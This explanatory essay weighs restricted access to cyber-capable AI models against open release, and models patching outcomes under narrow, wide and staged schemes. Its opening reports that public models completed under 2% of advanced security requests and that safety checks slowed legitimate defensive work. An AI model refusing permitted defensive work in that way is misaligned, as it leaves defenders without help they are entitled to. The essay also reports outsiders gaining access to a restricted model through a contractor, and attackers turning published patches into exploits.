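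OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August, after many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the Blue version 2% and the specialised Red model 95%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is meant for scanning code and checking patches, so its low score doesn't show that it fails at those jobs. But only Red supports testing whether a newly found flaw is exploitable, and defenders may need that evidence to persuade an overloaded maintainer to act.

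SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's own engineers used the Red model to find two high-severity flaws in Google's Chrome browser, which Google patched, and three critical flaws in a popular database. These are individual discoveries, so they can't show whether Daybreak's wider access led to more repairs than Glasswing's.

### Reports that outsiders used Mythos Preview

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company. Bloomberg said the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks and still had access.

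Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The accounts describe people using the hosted model, not copying its weights. A security executive told Fortune that the incident meant China must have breached Mythos too, but this was a guess.

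His better point was that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every new partner adds more. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outside testers only the access they need, for a limited time. The same rule would suit defenders, and it should cover contractors as well as the organisations on the official list.

### Who decides, and who is left out

Restricted access gives a private company power over who can check software with the best tools. After Canada's cybersecurity agency got access in June, BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* observed that the country still depended on an American company's will. Canada also depends on the US government. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* reports that Anthropic paused its rollout after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from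 using its models.

Restricting each new model in turn could keep the same organisations several months ahead of everyone else indefinitely. This makes the usual defence of restriction, that it is temporary while an open release is permanent, less convincing for a series of models, though it is still a good defence of restricting one.

A better answer is to change who decides on access. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the company schemes "limited in scope" and propose a federal programme. This would make the decisions more accountable to Americans, but a Canadian hospital would still depend on a foreign government. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for a public debate instead of talks only between companies and the executive branch. Published admission rules and a right of appeal would help under any of these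 arrangements.

Small defenders, such as volunteer maintainers and local governments, have a different complaint, which is that they may never get the tools or the staff to use them. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attackers can use one method against many weak targets, while each defender has to make a solution work in its own messy environment. Poorer countries also have reason to complain. According to a list repeated in Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, the countries given access in June include India and over a dozen rich countries but none in Africa or Latin America.

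Supporters can reply that a repair to Firefox protects its users everywhere, whether or not their governments have access to Mythos. This is a strong reply for widely used software with automatic updates, but it doesn't apply to a clinic whose supplier has gone out of business or a local government that wrote its own software. Early access wouldn't help them much either unless someone paid for staff to make the repairs, which is why Ee and Kraprayoon emphasize practical help so strongly.

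Critics also argue that restrictions stop only weak actors, because strong ones will copy the model anyway. Hostile states and rival laboratories may get round the restrictions, but most criminals can't, and delaying them by six months gives hospitals six more months to fix their systems. Against a hostile state, these fixes are the main benefit, so a provider that restricts its model without helping anyone fix software has little answer to this objection.

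R Street goes further and argues that finding and patching flaws, as defenders have always had to do, is a better strategy than tiered access. It is right that this is the remedy, but vetted access can still give defenders a head start on the work, and the open-source results show that they need one. The delay also disadvantages the ordinary public. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, so people without vetted access lose something even when they can use the public version.

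### Narrow or wide access for the invented model

Suppose one million systems run software with flaws that the hypothetical provider's model can find. The provider can keep limiting access to 50 organisations, which maintain the software on half of these systems, or it can admit 1,000 organisations, which maintain the software on 80% of them.

The 50 organisations need two months to find flaws and publish patches. The wide scheme needs three, because the provider has more applicants to vet and maintainers have more reports to handle. From then on, 30% of the systems that still lack an available patch install it each month. Counting from the first day of vetted access, an equivalent model becomes downloadable after 4 to 7 months, the lag AISI measured. The number patched by then is

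1,000,000 × *c* × (1 − 0.7^(*T* − *d*))

where *c* is the share of systems covered, *T* is the lead time and *d* is the delay before patches are ready.

The table also includes a staged scheme, in which the provider gives access to 50 organisations first and to the others two months later. The later group's patches are ready in month five.

| Scheme | Patched after 4 months | Patched after 7 months |
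|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 255,000 | 416,000 |
| Wide | 240,000 | 608,000 |
| Staged | 255,000 | 569,000 |

The narrow scheme is slightly better with four months because its patches arrive sooner, but with seven months the wide scheme protects 192,000 more systems. The staged scheme does as well as the narrow one with four months and nearly as well as the wide one with seven, so it is the safest choice for a provider that doesn't know how much time it will have.

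Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter for the seven-month case.

| Changed assumption | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access lets a copier publish an equivalent two months early | 416,000 | 408,000 |
| Overloaded maintainers need five months under the wide scheme, not three | 416,000 | 408,000 |
| The extra organisations raise coverage only to 55% | 416,000 | 418,000 |
| Only 10% of unpatched systems install a patch each month | 205,000 | 275,000 |

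If a leak or a backlog sets the wide scheme back two months, the narrow scheme becomes the better choice. Leaks become more likely as the provider admits more people. If each organisation gives access to 20 staff, and each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking that access, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the narrow scheme and 86% in the wide one. However, a leaked account gives a copier the model's answers, not the model itself. If the provider notices quickly and closes the account, the copier may not have enough answers to save two months.

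The same scheme is still better here when installation is slow, but the narrow scheme's total falls by 211,000, more than the original difference between the two schemes. Getting people to install updates can therefore matter more than deciding who gets access.

Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The Hacker News quotes a security researcher who says AI can turn this comparison into a working attack in 30 minutes. Unpatched systems may then be in danger before anyone can download an equivalent model. Before vendors publish their fixes, the provider should prepare customers to install them quickly.

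### How an outsider can judge a scheme

1. Check whether the provider has published an estimate of its lead time and said what would end or widen the restriction.

2. Look for the admission rules, including how a rejected organisation can appeal. A list of famous partners doesn't show whether smaller applicants had a fair chance.

3. Compare the flaws found with those confirmed, reported, patched and installed. If the provider publishes only the first number, nobody can tell how many systems are safer.

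4. Ask who outside the company has tested the model and checked the results, and whether those people may publish criticism.

5. Find out how many individuals have access, including contractors, when their access expires, and what the provider disclosed after any breach.

6. See what help reaches organisations without access. Money for maintainers and tools built into ordinary security products are better signs than free credits that nobody has time to use.

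7. Ask who can withdraw access and how much notice users would get, especially if they are in another country.
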